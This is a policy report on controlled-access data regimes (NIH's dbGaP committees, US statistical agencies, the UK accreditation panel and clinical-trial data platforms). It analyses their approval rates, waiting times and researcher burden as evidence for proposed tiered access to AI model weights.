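# Approval rates, delays and researcher burden in controlled-access data regimes, and what they predict for tiers of AI model weights

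## How a request for controlled data is handled

Under controlled access, the holder of sensitive research data releases them only to applicants whose named project it has reviewed and approved. Genomic repositories work this way, and national statistical agencies apply stricter versions to census and tax records. In genomics, an applicant submits a data access request (DAR), which a data access committee (DAC) approves or refuses. The main controlled-access genomic repository in the United States is the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's biomedical research agency, runs dbGaP, and the data come mostly from studies the NIH has funded.

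People who work on AI policy are interested in these regimes because of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Under a system of weight tiers, a developer would release weights only to users who meet set conditions, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Proponents look to controlled data because genome files pose a similar problem to weight files, in that outside researchers need the file itself and nobody can reliably take back a copy once it has been shared.

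NIH's 2007 policy covered genome-wide association studies, which compare genetic markers across many people to find those linked to a disease or trait. The 2014 Genomic Data Sharing Policy replaced it and covered more types of data, as The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* reported. Both policies had two tiers, one open to anyone and one controlled. Under the 2007 policy, users got the data at once but could not publish until 12 months after release. NIH (2014) dropped this embargo because users found the dates hard to track, especially in datasets with several of them, and risked breaking the rule by accident.

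Participants' consent determines which of the two tiers a study belongs to. The institution that submits the data reads its consent forms and decides whether they permit open release. If they do not, the institution writes down what the data may be used for. This restriction is called a data use limitation, and most of what follows depends on it.

### From application to deletion

BioData Catalyst, an NIH-backed platform for analysing such data, includes a sample application in its guide *Submitting a dbGaP Data Access Request*. The investigator in the sample wants to know how long people live after a blood stem cell transplant for sickle cell disease.

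NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* allows only a permanent employee at about the level of a professor or senior researcher to apply. The applicant must supervise a laboratory and be responsible for what its members do. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows may work on the data under such a person but may not request it. The applicant also needs an account in eRA Commons, NIH's grants system, where the institution must have registered them as a principal investigator. Many foreign organisations also have eRA Commons accounts, according to dbGaP's instructions. Since April 2025, however, under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in "countries of concern", a US government list that includes China and Russia, have had no access to the data.

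The investigator next chooses the data, and can see each study's design and files on its public pages before requesting anything. *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026), from NCBI, the NIH centre that operates the database, introduced a new form of these pages in September. Within a study, dbGaP sorts participants into consent groups according to the uses they agreed to. One group might have agreed to any health research and another only to research on a single disease. The groups do not overlap, so an investigator who wants every participant must request every group, and the project must fit the limitation on each.

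A single project can cover up to 200 studies, and dbGaP tracks and decides each request within it separately. Statistics about the system therefore depend on how requests are counted. The approval rate, for example, can differ considerably depending on whether a project with thirty datasets counts once or thirty times, and whether a resubmission counts as new.

The main part of the application is a research use statement of up to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words. It must set out the objectives, study design and analysis plan, and explain how the work fits the data use limitations. The investigator also writes a shorter summary for lay readers. For some datasets, the original submitter requires a letter from an institutional review board, the local committee that oversees research on human subjects, and dbGaP offers no way around this requirement. The investigator lists collaborators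 at the same institution and names an IT director who can vouch for the institution's computer systems. Collaborators elsewhere must file their own requests with the same title and research use statement. NIH (2026) estimates that the investigator's share of the form takes 45 minutes.

A submitted request goes to the signing official at the investigator's own institution, who can legally bind the institution to the terms of access and usually works in the sponsored research office. By approving the request, the official certifies that the institution has followed the relevant laws and its own policies, and that the applicant works there and meets the eligibility rules. Universities may add steps before approval. For example, the University of Washington's *How to request datasets from dbGaP and other federal repositories* tells applicants to complete a research security course and consult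 the IT director for the computing environment they plan to use.

The request then goes to the NIH data access committee (DAC) responsible for the dataset. According to NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*, some DACs serve one NIH institute, others serve several institutes with related interests, and a few handle the data of one large project such as The Cancer Genome Atlas. The committee can approve the request, send it back for revision or reject it. A rejection comes with a comment giving the reason, and the investigator may fix the problem and resubmit, so a rejection in dbGaP is often not final.

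As part of the request, the investigator and the signing official agree to NIH's Data Use Certification, a contract that takes effect on the day the committee approves the request. They promise to use the data only for the approved project, not to try to identify participants, and not to sell the data or share them with anyone outside the approval. They also accept that dbGaP will publish the investigator's name, the institution and the research use statement. They must tell NIH about any breach within 24 hours of identifying it and follow up with a written report within three business days. NIH calls such a breach a "data management incident"; "incident" here means any recorded breach of the terms of access, from a missing citation to unauthorised sharing.

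The investigator can then download encrypted files and a key to open them. The university stores the data on its own servers or in a commercial cloud account, and attests that it meets the security rules in NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information. According to University of Michigan's *NIH Issues Update on Genomic Data Sharing*, these rules apply whether or not NIH funds the project. NIH now requires repositories to log who downloaded what and when, but it learns what the laboratory does with the files afterwards mainly from the laboratory itself.

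Access lasts one year. Before it expires, the investigator must either renew or close the project, and either way must report publications, progress, any breaches and any resulting intellectual property. dbGaP sends reminders 30 and 14 days before expiry, and suspends the investigator's account if it has received neither a renewal nor a close-out form 42 days after the project expires. An investigator who moves to another university has to close the project and apply again from there, because the first university's signature does not cover work at the new one.

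Closing a project requires destroying every copy of the data, including derived data and cloud backups, and the signing official must confirm the destruction to NIH. The institution may, however, keep an encrypted copy of the minimum needed for retention rules, journal policies or checks of the published results. Using that copy to answer new questions requires a fresh request, even if the questions fall within the scope of the original approval.

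### What the committee decides

Under the 2014 policy, DACs decide "primarily" on whether the research, "as described in the access request", conforms to the data use limitations. For the sickle cell project, the committee checks whether 300 words of text fit the consent terms of each group. If a consent group had agreed only to research on heart disease, the committee should reject the request for that group, even if the science was good and the scientist trustworthy.

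Commenters on NIH's 2014 genomic data sharing policy proposed that the institutions that had submitted data should be able to review requests for it. NIH answered that its data access committees already did this on the institutions' behalf, applying the limits on use that the institutions had supplied, in order to respect the wishes of the people who gave their DNA.

DACs may also ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if the research might stigmatise a group. Under the version of the Data Use Certification that took effect in January 2025, NIH can reject a request or stop a project over potential harm to participants or to national security, or for any reason at its discretion. A committee using this power against an applicant would still rely largely on what the applicant and the institution had written.

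NIH gives applicants a list of three common reasons for rejection, none of which involves finding out that an applicant has lied. They are a review board letter that does not meet the requirements, a research use statement that does not match the limits on how the data may be used, and errors about personnel, such as naming oneself as the signing official or using a private email address.

In the 2025 agreement, the applicant's institution certifies that the research use statement is "truthful and accurate". The research-use terms of the previous version did not include this sentence. If the statement turns out to be false, NIH has clear grounds to cut off access, but the committee has no routine step for checking whether it is true.

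NIH checks applicants' identities and has recently tightened these checks. The *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (NIH, 2025) requires repositories to turn away anyone who applies from an address such as Gmail. The eventual aim is formal identity proofing to a federal standard. Until a repository has that in place, it may use substitutes, such as confirming that the applicant and the signing official both use the institution's email domain. Staff may also search PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, to see whether the applicant has published. The guidebook set a deadline of February 2026 for these identity checks. *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026), a presentation to NIH staff, gave 1 April as the date for the security standards. The identity checks establish that applicants are real and hold the posts they claim, but provide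 little evidence of what they intend.

### Screening and friction

The case for or against such regimes depends on distinguishing screening from friction. Screening means identifying applicants who would misuse the material and refusing them. Friction is the time, money and effort that every applicant must spend to get access, whatever their intentions. A DAC that refuses a request to use a heart disease dataset for a sickle cell project has done its job, but it has not screened anyone in this sense, because the applicant was open about a plan that did not fit the dataset's permitted use.

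Screening is hardest when applicants conceal their identity or how they intend to use the data. If someone wanted the sickle cell data to identify the patients, the committee would reject an honest request but would probably approve one that copied the aims of an ordinary survival study, because it would have no evidence to the contrary. The larger obstacle would be the earlier requirement to hold a senior post at an institution registered with NIH and find a signing official willing to put the institution's name to the request. Any screening of people in dbGaP therefore falls mostly to employers and depends on rank and affiliation, which are at best rough proxies for good intentions.

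The same requirement excludes or delays honest researchers. A postdoctoral fellow with a good idea cannot apply, and a professor must wait for the signing official. The requirement may also deter some bad-faith applicants who have an easier way to get what they want.

Anyone can download open data such as the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. NIH's 2014 policy asks people who take such data from NIH repositories only to credit the source and not to try to identify participants. Registration adds a name and an email address. Under a draft policy of December 2025, NIH (2025) would not count a repository as controlled-access if it only has users register or gives them non-binding guidance. The repository would have to at least review each request before releasing data, authenticate the requester's identity, restrict access by countries of concern and meet a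 recognised security standard. NIH goes further for its own repositories. Under the standards that NIH (2025) issued that September, federal employees review the requests and authorise access.

Statistical agencies rely more on vetting researchers and controlling where they use the data. The US Census Bureau runs background checks on outside researchers and swears them to confidentiality for life. It keeps the records on its own systems, and staff inspect results before researchers may take them out. If the Bureau misjudges someone, it still holds the data and can close that person's account. NIH has usually sent researchers a copy of the data instead. Under its 2014 policy, when a participant withdraws consent, the submitting institution can have that person's data removed from the repository, but some data already distributed for approved research "cannot be retrieved".

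## How often genomic data committees approve requests

NIH's data access committees approved around 78% of the roughly 47,200 requests for restricted genomic data that researchers filed in fiscal year 2023, with similar rates for applicants in different countries. These figures come from *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. NIH supplied the figures, and they cover the 21 restricted repositories of human genomic data that it runs or supports, so they are the best current guide to the system as a whole.

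The rate was much the same in the early years. One of the first committees dealt only with the Genetic Association Information Network (GAIN), a group of six genome-wide association studies. It began work in June 2007, and by the end of 2011 it had received 945 project requests and approved 749 (79%). Just over half of the proposed uses were for research on the conditions the six studies covered. Most of the rest were for other purposes, with 26% for developing new methods and 17% for adding GAIN participants to another study as a comparison group.

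NIH reported a lower rate between these two dates. In slides explaining its 2014 policy, NIH said it had received 30,374 requests since 2007 and approved 20,272, or 67%. It probably refused fewer than 33%, because some of the remaining requests were probably still under review or back with the applicant at the time of the count. NIH also seems to have counted requests differently from GAIN's committee, which counted whole projects. The 30,374 requests came from 3,597 investigators, more than eight each on average, which suggests that NIH counted every dataset in a project separately.

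Other data holders have approved a larger share. The International Cancer Genome Consortium, which pools tumour genomes from research teams in 15 jurisdictions, had refused nobody by June 2012. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* (Joly, Dove and colleagues, 2012) reported that its access office had approved 19 projects with 123 users in just under two years. The office returned some applications because they contained inaccurate or ambiguous information, but it did not count these as rejections. Nineteen projects is also a small sample, since a committee that refused one project in seven would still have about one chance in twenty of approving 19 in a row. Outside genomic repositories, the holders of one set of Alzheimer's trial data approved 92% of requests, according to *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data*.

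### Why committees refuse

NIH lists three common reasons for rejection, and two of them are mostly paperwork problems. dbGaP notes on a study's public page when the data require an ethics letter, and applicants who miss the note or submit an inadequate letter can expect a rejection. Personnel errors include leaving out the IT director and listing a collaborator from another university as a colleague at the applicant's own. dbGaP takes the signing official's details automatically from NIH's grants system, so an account set up incorrectly there can also cause problems.

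How often such errors occur depends partly on what the data holder asks for. The cancer consortium required an ethics letter only if the applicant's own country or region required ethics review, and it took the applicant's word on that. Joly and colleagues wrote that the ethics section relied on self-reporting and good faith. Under those rules, 18 of the 19 approved projects needed no letter, and a missing letter was very unlikely to become a leading cause of refusal. At first applicants could also submit an official waiver, but the office removed this option because it confused them.

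NIH has changed its application form in ways that should reduce personnel errors. NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a filing about the paperwork dbGaP requires, describes a new system in which investigators can search for their signing official and IT director. They can also add outside collaborators to the same application, which the old system did not allow. If the approval rate rises after this change, the reason may be fewer errors rather than more lenient committees.

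The third common reason is a research use statement that does not match the data use limitation. Some of these mismatches occur because the applicant described the project too vaguely. If a dataset is restricted to heart disease research and the applicant writes only that the project will "examine common genetic variants", the committee cannot tell whether the use is permitted. The applicant can fix this by adding a sentence.

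Other mismatches are real. If the sickle cell project requests a heart disease dataset, for example, the investigator has to drop that dataset. Consent restrictions can also rule out a whole class of users. GAO gives the example of companies, which cannot use the data if participants did not agree to share it with for-profit organisations. NIH's list of reasons for refusal gives no percentages, so it does not show what share of refusals an applicant could fix.

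Since April 2024, NIH has also required its committees to reject every new request from China, Russia and the other countries of concern, even if it is revised. Researchers in those countries filed about 7% of requests in fiscal year 2023. If they had kept applying at that rate, and committees had kept approving 78% of everyone else's requests, the overall approval rate would have fallen to about 73%. A drop of that size would not necessarily mean that committees had become stricter with other applicants.

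### What resubmission does to the rate

Applicants can usually revise and resubmit a failed request, although a request for revision can expire. The signing official can also send an application back before any committee sees it, and the committees' approval rate may not include such cases.

Second attempts greatly increase the share of investigators who get data. Suppose 100 investigators each file one request and the committee approves 78. If the other 22 all try again with the same 78% chance, about 17 succeed, raising the total to about 95. A third round raises it to about 99. In general, if a share *p* passes at each attempt and everyone who fails tries again, the share admitted after *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

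The published approval rate may not show the effect of resubmissions. After two rounds, the committee in this example has approved 95 of 100 investigators, but it has made 122 decisions, so its approval rate per decision is still 78%. If NIH counts each attempt as a request, it could report a 78% approval rate while turning away only one investigator in twenty. If it records only the latest status of each request, the 78% already includes successful resubmissions, and more than one request in five never succeeds.

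The calculation also assumes that every refused applicant tries again, with the same chance of success as the first time. If only half of them reapply, the share admitted after two rounds is 87%. If a quarter of refusals are for uses that the consent terms do not permit, and all the other refused applicants reapply, it is 91%. The chance of success could rise on the second attempt, because the committee has to tell applicants why it rejected their requests. An applicant who only forgot to name an IT director will nearly always be approved the next time.

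The approval rate also depends on whether it is calculated by project or by dataset, because one project can request several datasets. Suppose nine investigators each request one dataset and get it, while a tenth requests 30 and gets none because the statement is too vague. The approval rate is 90% by project but 23% by dataset. If experienced laboratories request the most datasets and write the best applications, the rate by dataset will instead be higher than the rate by project.

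A researcher who needs to combine several datasets may not get them all, even if each committee approves most requests. If five committees decided independently and each had a 78% chance of approving a request at the first attempt, the chance of obtaining all five datasets at the first attempt would be 29%. Real decisions are not independent, because the committees read the same research use statement and a good one helps with every dataset. But the consent terms differ, and a single refusal can leave a study without the patients or the comparison group it needs.

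### Official counts that do not fit together

NIH has published very different figures for the number of requests it receives. Some are estimates it prepares for the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the paperwork that federal agencies impose on the public. These estimates appear in the 2026 filing and its two recent predecessors, NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2019) and *Supporting Statement A* (2022). Other figures are running totals of approvals. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* gives the total up to July 2018. Lyric Jorgenson, NIH's associate director for science policy, gave a more recent total in a statement published in The New York Times' *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026).

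| Period | Investigators | Requests | Approvals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2007 to 2014 or later | 3,597 | 30,374 | 20,272 | NIH slides |
| Total, 2007 to July 2018 | – | – | 42,292 | NIH |
| Total, 2007 to January 2026 | – | – | over 92,000 | The New York Times |
| Per year, 2019 estimate | 1,500 | 2,300 | – | NIH |
| Per year, 2022 estimate | 3,900 | 39,000 | – | NIH |
| Fiscal year 2023 | – | 47,200 | about 36,800 (78%) | GAO |
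| Per year, 2026 estimate | 1,123 | 4,430 | – | NIH |

The 2023 figure is too high to fit the running totals. Approving 78% of 47,200 requests would mean about 36,800 approvals in that year alone. But total approvals grew by only about 50,000 between July 2018 and January 2026, an average of about 6,600 a year. That would leave only 13,000 approvals for the other six and a half years.

The number of requests in 2023 does not appear to have been unusual. NIH told GAO that countries of concern sent an average of more than 2,500 requests a year from fiscal year 2018 through 2024. If they made up about 7% of the total every year, as they did in 2023, NIH received around 36,000 requests a year. At a 78% approval rate, NIH would have approved about 195,000 requests in those seven years, more than twice the number Jorgenson gave for the whole period since 2007.

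The 2019 estimate, by contrast, is too low to be consistent with the number of approvals. Approvals rose by 22,000 in the less than four years between the slides and July 2018, so the committees were approving at least 5,700 requests a year. The two-year average that NIH used in 2019 was only 2,300 submissions a year, so the two figures must refer to different things.

The figures likely differ partly because a single dbGaP project can cover many datasets. An official estimating how long the paperwork takes might count completed applications, while the committees' records would show a decision on each dataset. The 2,300 applications in the 2019 estimate would then have produced 5,700 approvals if each led to two or three approved datasets. The 4,430 in the 2026 estimate could also be a count of applications.

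Renewals could explain the much larger figures. The 47,200 requests in 2023 may include renewals, while the running totals may count only the first approval of each dataset. For both to be right, investigators would have to keep each dataset for about five and a half years on average, since 36,800 approvals a year is roughly 5.6 times 6,600. That is a long time, but a laboratory that keeps using the same reference data could easily need it.

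The 2022 estimate of 39,000 is close to the 2023 count and may also have included renewals. If it did, NIH counted renewals twice, because it added another 39,000 responses for renewals and project closures.

The set of repositories may also differ, since the 2023 figure covers 21 of them and the 2026 estimate covers requests made through dbGaP. This probably explains less than it appears to, because many of NIH's genomic repositories already take requests through dbGaP. Some non-genomic repositories have recently started to do so too, which should have raised the 2026 estimate.

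The number of investigators is harder to explain. It rose from 1,500 in the 2019 estimate to 3,900 in 2022, then fell to 1,123 in 2026. Counting datasets instead of projects changes the number of requests but not the number of people making them. Renewals might explain the 2022 peak if NIH included everyone extending existing access, but NIH presented both changes as changes in demand. In 2022 it wrote that data access requests had been increasing every year, and raised its estimate from two requests per investigator to ten. In 2026 it attributed the drop in paperwork to fewer investigators and only four requests from each.

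If that account is right, the number of requests fell by nearly 90% between the 2022 and 2026 estimates. The ban on countries of concern can explain only a small part of the fall, because their researchers had filed just 7% of requests. The new application system lets collaborators share one form, but it cannot explain the fall either, because NIH based the 2026 estimate on requests that researchers had already submitted. An unreported change in how NIH counts requests seems more likely than a collapse in the use of its data, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

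The uncertainty affects the approval rate as well as the volume. A renewal with no changes should be easier to approve than a new project, so a total that mixes the two will make first-time applicants look more successful than they are. If half of the 2023 requests were renewals and the committees approved 90% of those, they approved 66% of the new ones, close to the 67% in NIH's earlier slides. The apparent rise to 78% would then come from including renewals, not from better applications or more lenient committees.

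## Approval and waiting times for official statistics and clinical-trial data

Statistical agencies and holders of clinical-trial data follow different rules from NIH's genomic committees. Most that publish approval figures also approve a large majority of requests, but waiting times vary widely. In the UK, reviewing a project that uses official statistics takes under two working days on average. One team that requested controlled-access trial data typically waited about eight months.

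### How statistical agencies vet researchers

The United States has 16 official statistical agencies and units, which used to run separate application procedures for outside researchers. A 2018 law required them to adopt a common one, the Standard Application Process (SAP), and since December 2022 researchers have applied through a single web portal. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), one of the 16, manages the portal, but each agency keeps its own data and decides who may use them.

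According to NCSES's *SAP Portal Information Collection Request (ICR)* (2025), reviewers consider whether they can trust the applicants to handle the data properly and whether law, policy and ethics allow the proposed use. They also consider whether the data could expose someone, whether the place where the researchers will work limits unauthorised use, and whether the results could reveal anything about an individual. Applicants have to explain why public data cannot answer their question. NIH's genomic committees concentrate instead on whether the participants' consent permits the use.

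An agency can approve an application, reject it, or ask the applicant to revise and resubmit it. Rejected applicants can appeal. Approved applicants must then meet the agency's security requirements, which may include a background check, before they get access. This step takes place outside the portal, so an applicant who passed the project review but failed the background check would presumably still count as an approval in the SAP's statistics.

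The Census Bureau takes applications through the same portal. Successful applicants work at secure sites called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), subject to the background checks, lifetime oath and inspection of results described earlier. Outside researchers have used restricted Census Bureau records in more than 600 projects there, according to the bureau's *Newly Available Information on FSRDC Projects Using Census Bureau Data*.

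Much of the screening of proposals at these centres happens before or between formal decisions. In *About the Agency*, the U.S. Census Bureau offers applicants staff help with preparing a proposal, to "improve the likelihood of approval". Staff can presumably steer people away from hopeless projects, which then never appear in the figures as refusals. Reviewers also send proposals back. In one log, NCSES's *Application History*, the Census Bureau approved a project on its fourth submission, after repeated requests for changes. An eventual approval can therefore hide several rounds of review, though a single log does not show how common this is.

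Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK requires separate accreditation for researchers, their projects and the "trusted research environments" that hold the data. These environments are secure computing systems in which researchers work without taking a copy away. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* describes the independent panel that oversees all three accreditations. The panel checks that projects are feasible, ethical and likely to serve the public good. The authority's *Public Registers* list the accredited researchers and projects.

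### Approvals and review times at US agencies

Researchers submitted 317 applications through the SAP in 2025 and 1,191 since its launch, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The other 874 came in the first two years, about 437 a year, so applications fell by roughly 27% in 2025. This may reflect reduced access rather than less interest from researchers, because four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application round or withdrew datasets from the catalogue that year. Those agencies had received 56% of all applications up to September 2024, according to agency counts in Madray's *The Standard Application Process*, presented for NCSES. One of them, the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, accepts applications only in June. It received 177 in its first two rounds and skipped the third, which alone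 could account for most of the drop.

According to Madray, the agencies had approved 76% of applications and rejected 24% by September 2024. That approval rate is close to NIH's 78% for genomic data. The SAP rate was 89% in July 2023 and fell to 69% by April 2024 before partly recovering. The IRS's annual round may have contributed to the swing, since its decisions on many applications would have arrived at about the same time.

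The similarity to NIH's rate may be a coincidence, because the two systems count different things. The SAP counts a project once, however many datasets it needs. One application on the Census Bureau's list, about Social Security benefits and imprisonment, covers more than 20 datasets. NCSES also leaves revised versions out of its count of applications. If its approval rate excludes them too, the 24% are projects that agencies finally turned down, whereas NIH's 22% may include many requests that succeeded on a later attempt. The statistical agencies would then be considerably stricter than the genomic committees.

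The published SAP approval rate is higher than the share of applicants who get approval, because it leaves out those who give up. The portal automatically withdraws an application after six months without activity, and NCSES excludes withdrawn applications from all its figures. Suppose agencies approve 76 applications, reject 24, and ask another 15 applicants for changes but never get a reply. The published approval rate would be 76%, but only 66% of applicants would have been approved.

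Agencies have 84 days to review an application that needs only one agency's permission, and 168 days if it needs more than one. In 2025 they took 53 and 129 days on average. The averages since launch are 75 and 115 days, so single-agency reviews have become faster and multi-agency reviews slower. Some data also need permission from a body outside the SAP, such as a state government. Those applications have no deadline and have taken 196 days on average.

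Only 17 applications had sought to combine data from different agencies by the end of 2025. Under NCSES's *SAP Reviewer Checklist*, a decision of "Not Approved" by any one agency ends the review of such an application for every agency involved.

These averages probably understate the delays in 2025, since applications stuck at paused agencies have no final review time to include. They also exclude delays after approval. The IRS approved projects from its June 2024 round, but a freeze on its personnel functions prevented it from onboarding the researchers. The projects were still on hold in January 2026, about 19 months after the researchers had applied. In July 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, citing a lack of resources, suspended access to all but six of its restricted datasets and cancelled most of the ongoing projects that used the others. The six account for about 80% of its applications,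 so most applicants could still get the data they wanted. None of these interruptions was related to the researchers' trustworthiness.

### How the UK cut its review time

The UK panel's average time to review a project fell from 19 working days in 2021 to 1.75 by 2025. In its first five years, the panel accredited more than 6,200 researchers, 1,300 projects and 12 research environments, according to the UK Statistics Authority.

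Part of the gain came from scheduling, because the panel now assesses projects online as they arrive instead of at monthly meetings. A month has about 21 working days, so an application would have waited ten or eleven days on average for the next meeting. Ending the meetings could therefore explain more than half of the 17 days saved.

The panel's secretariat now approves simple, low-risk projects itself, using a standard tool. These made up 55% of projects in 2025 and took 0.63 working days on average. Panel members with relevant expertise reviewed the other 45%, including projects that link datasets for the first time, in 3.1 working days. The panel also simplified its forms and refined its definition of the public good.

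The Authority's account gives the number of accreditations but not the number of refusals, so it does not show whether faster review made the panel more lenient. The 1.75-day figure excludes the time needed to accredit the researcher and the time a research environment takes to prepare the files, so it is not the researcher's full wait for data. The panel's chair, Paul Boyle, acknowledged that its reviews were only one part of the process. The panel plans to make the environments report their own turnaround times and is working with them to measure how long the whole process takes.

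### Approval rates for clinical-trial data

Trial data come from universities, government institutes and drug companies, and each can set its own terms. The table shows that approval rates for trial data vary much more than those for genomic data or official statistics. Its figures come from *Data sharing in clinical trials* (Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues, 2017), *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* (Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues, 2020), and the report on the Alzheimer's trial data mentioned earlier.

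| Data | Period | Requests | Approved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLCO cancer screening trial | Nov 2012 to Oct 2016 | 215 | 199 (93%) | Zhu and colleagues |
| National Lung Screening Trial | Nov 2012 to Oct 2016 | 240 | 214 (89%) | Zhu and colleagues |
| A4 and LEARN Alzheimer's studies | Dec 2018 to May 2024 | 1,506 | 1,382 (92%) | *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data* |
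| YODA, SOAR and ClinicalStudyDataRequest together | 2013 to 2015 | 234 | 154 (66%) | Zhu and colleagues |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest, unlisted studies only | to Dec 2019 | 1,429 | 559 (39%) | Ventresca and colleagues |

The first two trials belong to the US National Cancer Institute, which shares their data through its Cancer Data Access System. PLCO tested screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer in almost 155,000 people, and the lung trial compared two kinds of scan in almost 55,000 current and former smokers. The institute's reviewers check that a request is clear and that the data can answer the question. They do not judge scientific merit or look for duplicate projects. Most refusals were for projects that the available data could not support.

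The institute also had fewer grounds for refusal than a genomic committee. The trials' old consent forms neither mentioned broad sharing nor prohibited it, and an ethics board allowed the institute to share the data once it had removed identifying details. None of the data was restricted to one disease, the way some genomic datasets are reserved for heart disease research. Many applicants were also insiders, with a third of the approved PLCO projects coming from people at the institute or the trial's own screening centres.

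A4 tested a drug in older people who had signs of Alzheimer's disease in the brain but no symptoms, and LEARN followed people who had volunteered for A4 but lacked those signs. Participants in both had agreed to broad sharing of their data. Requests came from amateur "citizen scientists" as well as professionals, and most of the approved requesters worked at universities or research institutes. Requesters in China received 210 approvals, 15% of the total and more than those in any other country except the United States. NIH's 78% approval rate predates its ban on requests from China, so the ban does not explain the gap between that rate and the 92% here.

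The platforms in the last two rows share mainly drug companies' trials, and they examine requests more closely. At ClinicalStudyDataRequest, a consortium of companies and research funders, a secretariat checks each proposal, then the trial's sponsor reviews it, then an independent panel does. YODA, a Yale University project that handles Johnson & Johnson's trials, checks that the proposal is complete and has scientific merit, and consults outside reviewers if it cannot verify the merit itself. At Vivli, a non-profit platform that listed over 4,900 studies by early 2020, an administrator checks the form, the data's owner checks feasibility, and a panel or other approving body assesses merit. Ventresca and colleagues describe this procedure but give no approval rate for Vivli.

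The 39% in the last row covers only requests for trials that the sponsor had not listed as available. Some sponsors had not prepared the files. The published counts of 559 approvals, 843 denials and 51 pending requests add up to 1,453, which is 24 more than the stated total, but denials still clearly outnumbered approvals. Among companies with at least 40 such requests, the approval rate ranged from 9% at Eisai to 74% at GlaxoSmithKline, which suggests that the outcome depended heavily on which company owned the trial.

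Company policies can also exclude research because of what it might find. The drug company Amgen generally does not support projects that use patient-level data to re-examine safety and efficacy issues already covered in a product's labelling. If Amgen declines a request, an independent panel makes the final decision. A policy like this lowers the approval rate without protecting any patient's privacy, and it may turn away the researchers whose work is most useful to the public.

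Requests for company data take months. Ventresca and colleagues were collecting data from trials of heparin, a blood thinner, in cancer patients, and got data from two of the trials through ClinicalStudyDataRequest. They filled in the form in 30 to 60 minutes, but each request then took about four months for review and a data-sharing agreement. Asking a trial's scientists directly took between four months and four years. The whole project, including the analysis, took six and a half years.

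### Waiting 270 days or 8 days

The most direct comparison of controlled and open data comes from a privacy study, *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* (Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues, 2025). It set out to measure how much identifying detail remained in trial data that the data's owners regarded as anonymous. The researchers also recorded how long it took to obtain the data. From May 2021 they requested 86 datasets from 15 sources and received 76. Owners refused five requests because they did not accept the study as a valid reason for sharing. Three datasets were listed in a catalogue but not ready, one request got no reply, and one dataset was a duplicate.

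The team analysed 70 datasets. The 39 controlled ones took an average of 270 days to obtain, and the 31 open ones took 8 days. The open average is above zero only because of one dataset, whose owner agreed to share it almost immediately but then took 241 days to find and send it. The other 30 arrived on the day the team asked. The medians, 238 days for controlled datasets and zero for open ones, better describe the typical wait.

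Rodriguez and colleagues blamed the long waits on forms and on negotiations between legal departments. Nine of the controlled datasets required only an application with the researchers' CVs and an outline of the research question. Another 16 also required a signed data-sharing agreement, and the remaining 14 required both an agreement and work inside a trusted research environment. Some of the delay probably arose at the team's own university, where the contracts department was so overloaded that the team stopped pursuing controlled datasets from the journals *BMJ* and *PLOS One*.

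The study does not show that controlled access added 262 days, because the controlled and open datasets also differed in other ways. About 80% of the controlled datasets covered a complete trial, compared with 23% of the open ones, most of which held only the variables for the main analysis. The median controlled dataset had 449 variables and the median open one had 92. The controlled trials also tended to be older, and nearly all had run at several sites, while almost half of the open trials had used only one. Large, old trials with many partners might take longer to release even without a review, since someone has to find and prepare the files and settle who has the right to share them.

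The sample also has fewer independent waits than datasets, because the team usually requested about five datasets from each source and one agreement could cover several of them. If negotiating a single contract for five datasets took 240 days, the average would include five waits of 240 days. A few slow organisations could therefore account for much of the result. The team belonged to a well-known university and said this probably helped it get the data. Researchers without that affiliation might have waited longer or received less.

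A cleaner test would follow the same datasets as their owner moved them from controlled to open access, or compare similar trials from one owner under both systems. Even so, there is little doubt that controlled access adds delay, since agreements and reviews take time and the median wait for open data was zero days.

Some of the open datasets were not safe to share. Seven of the 70 datasets still contained direct identifiers such as birth dates or initials, and six of those seven were open. The owners of controlled data may have prepared their files more carefully, a benefit that does not depend on how well they judge applicants.

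### Vetting people once or reviewing every project

A regime that accredits people separately from projects, as the UK does, can check a researcher's training and background once and rely on the result for later work. In the United States, researchers who use data from several statistical agencies may have to repeat some steps because each agency has its own security training (Federal Register notice, 2025). NCSES reports that a working group is responsible for finding ways for agencies to share credentials that applicants have already completed.

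The UK already accredited researchers separately in 2021, when its project reviews took 19 working days. It later cut that to 1.75 working days by changing the project review itself, so separate accreditation alone does not explain the gap between the UK and the US, where the figure is 53 calendar days. Accrediting people in advance may have made those changes easier, since a secretariat can approve a routine project more comfortably if someone has already vetted the researchers and the data will stay in an approved environment.

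Trial data show a similar contrast. Project Data Sphere, a platform for cancer trials, vets the researcher and requires no separate data-sharing agreement for many of its datasets. Ventresca and colleagues cite one team that got access there within days and found ClinicalStudyDataRequest needlessly slow. Again, vetting people is only one difference, because Project Data Sphere also avoids negotiations between lawyers and covers trials whose owners had already decided to share them.

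Vetting researchers cannot replace project review where consent limits how the data can be used, because an honest, accredited scientist can still propose a use that participants did not agree to. Broader consent, as in A4 and LEARN, largely removes this reason for reviewing every project.

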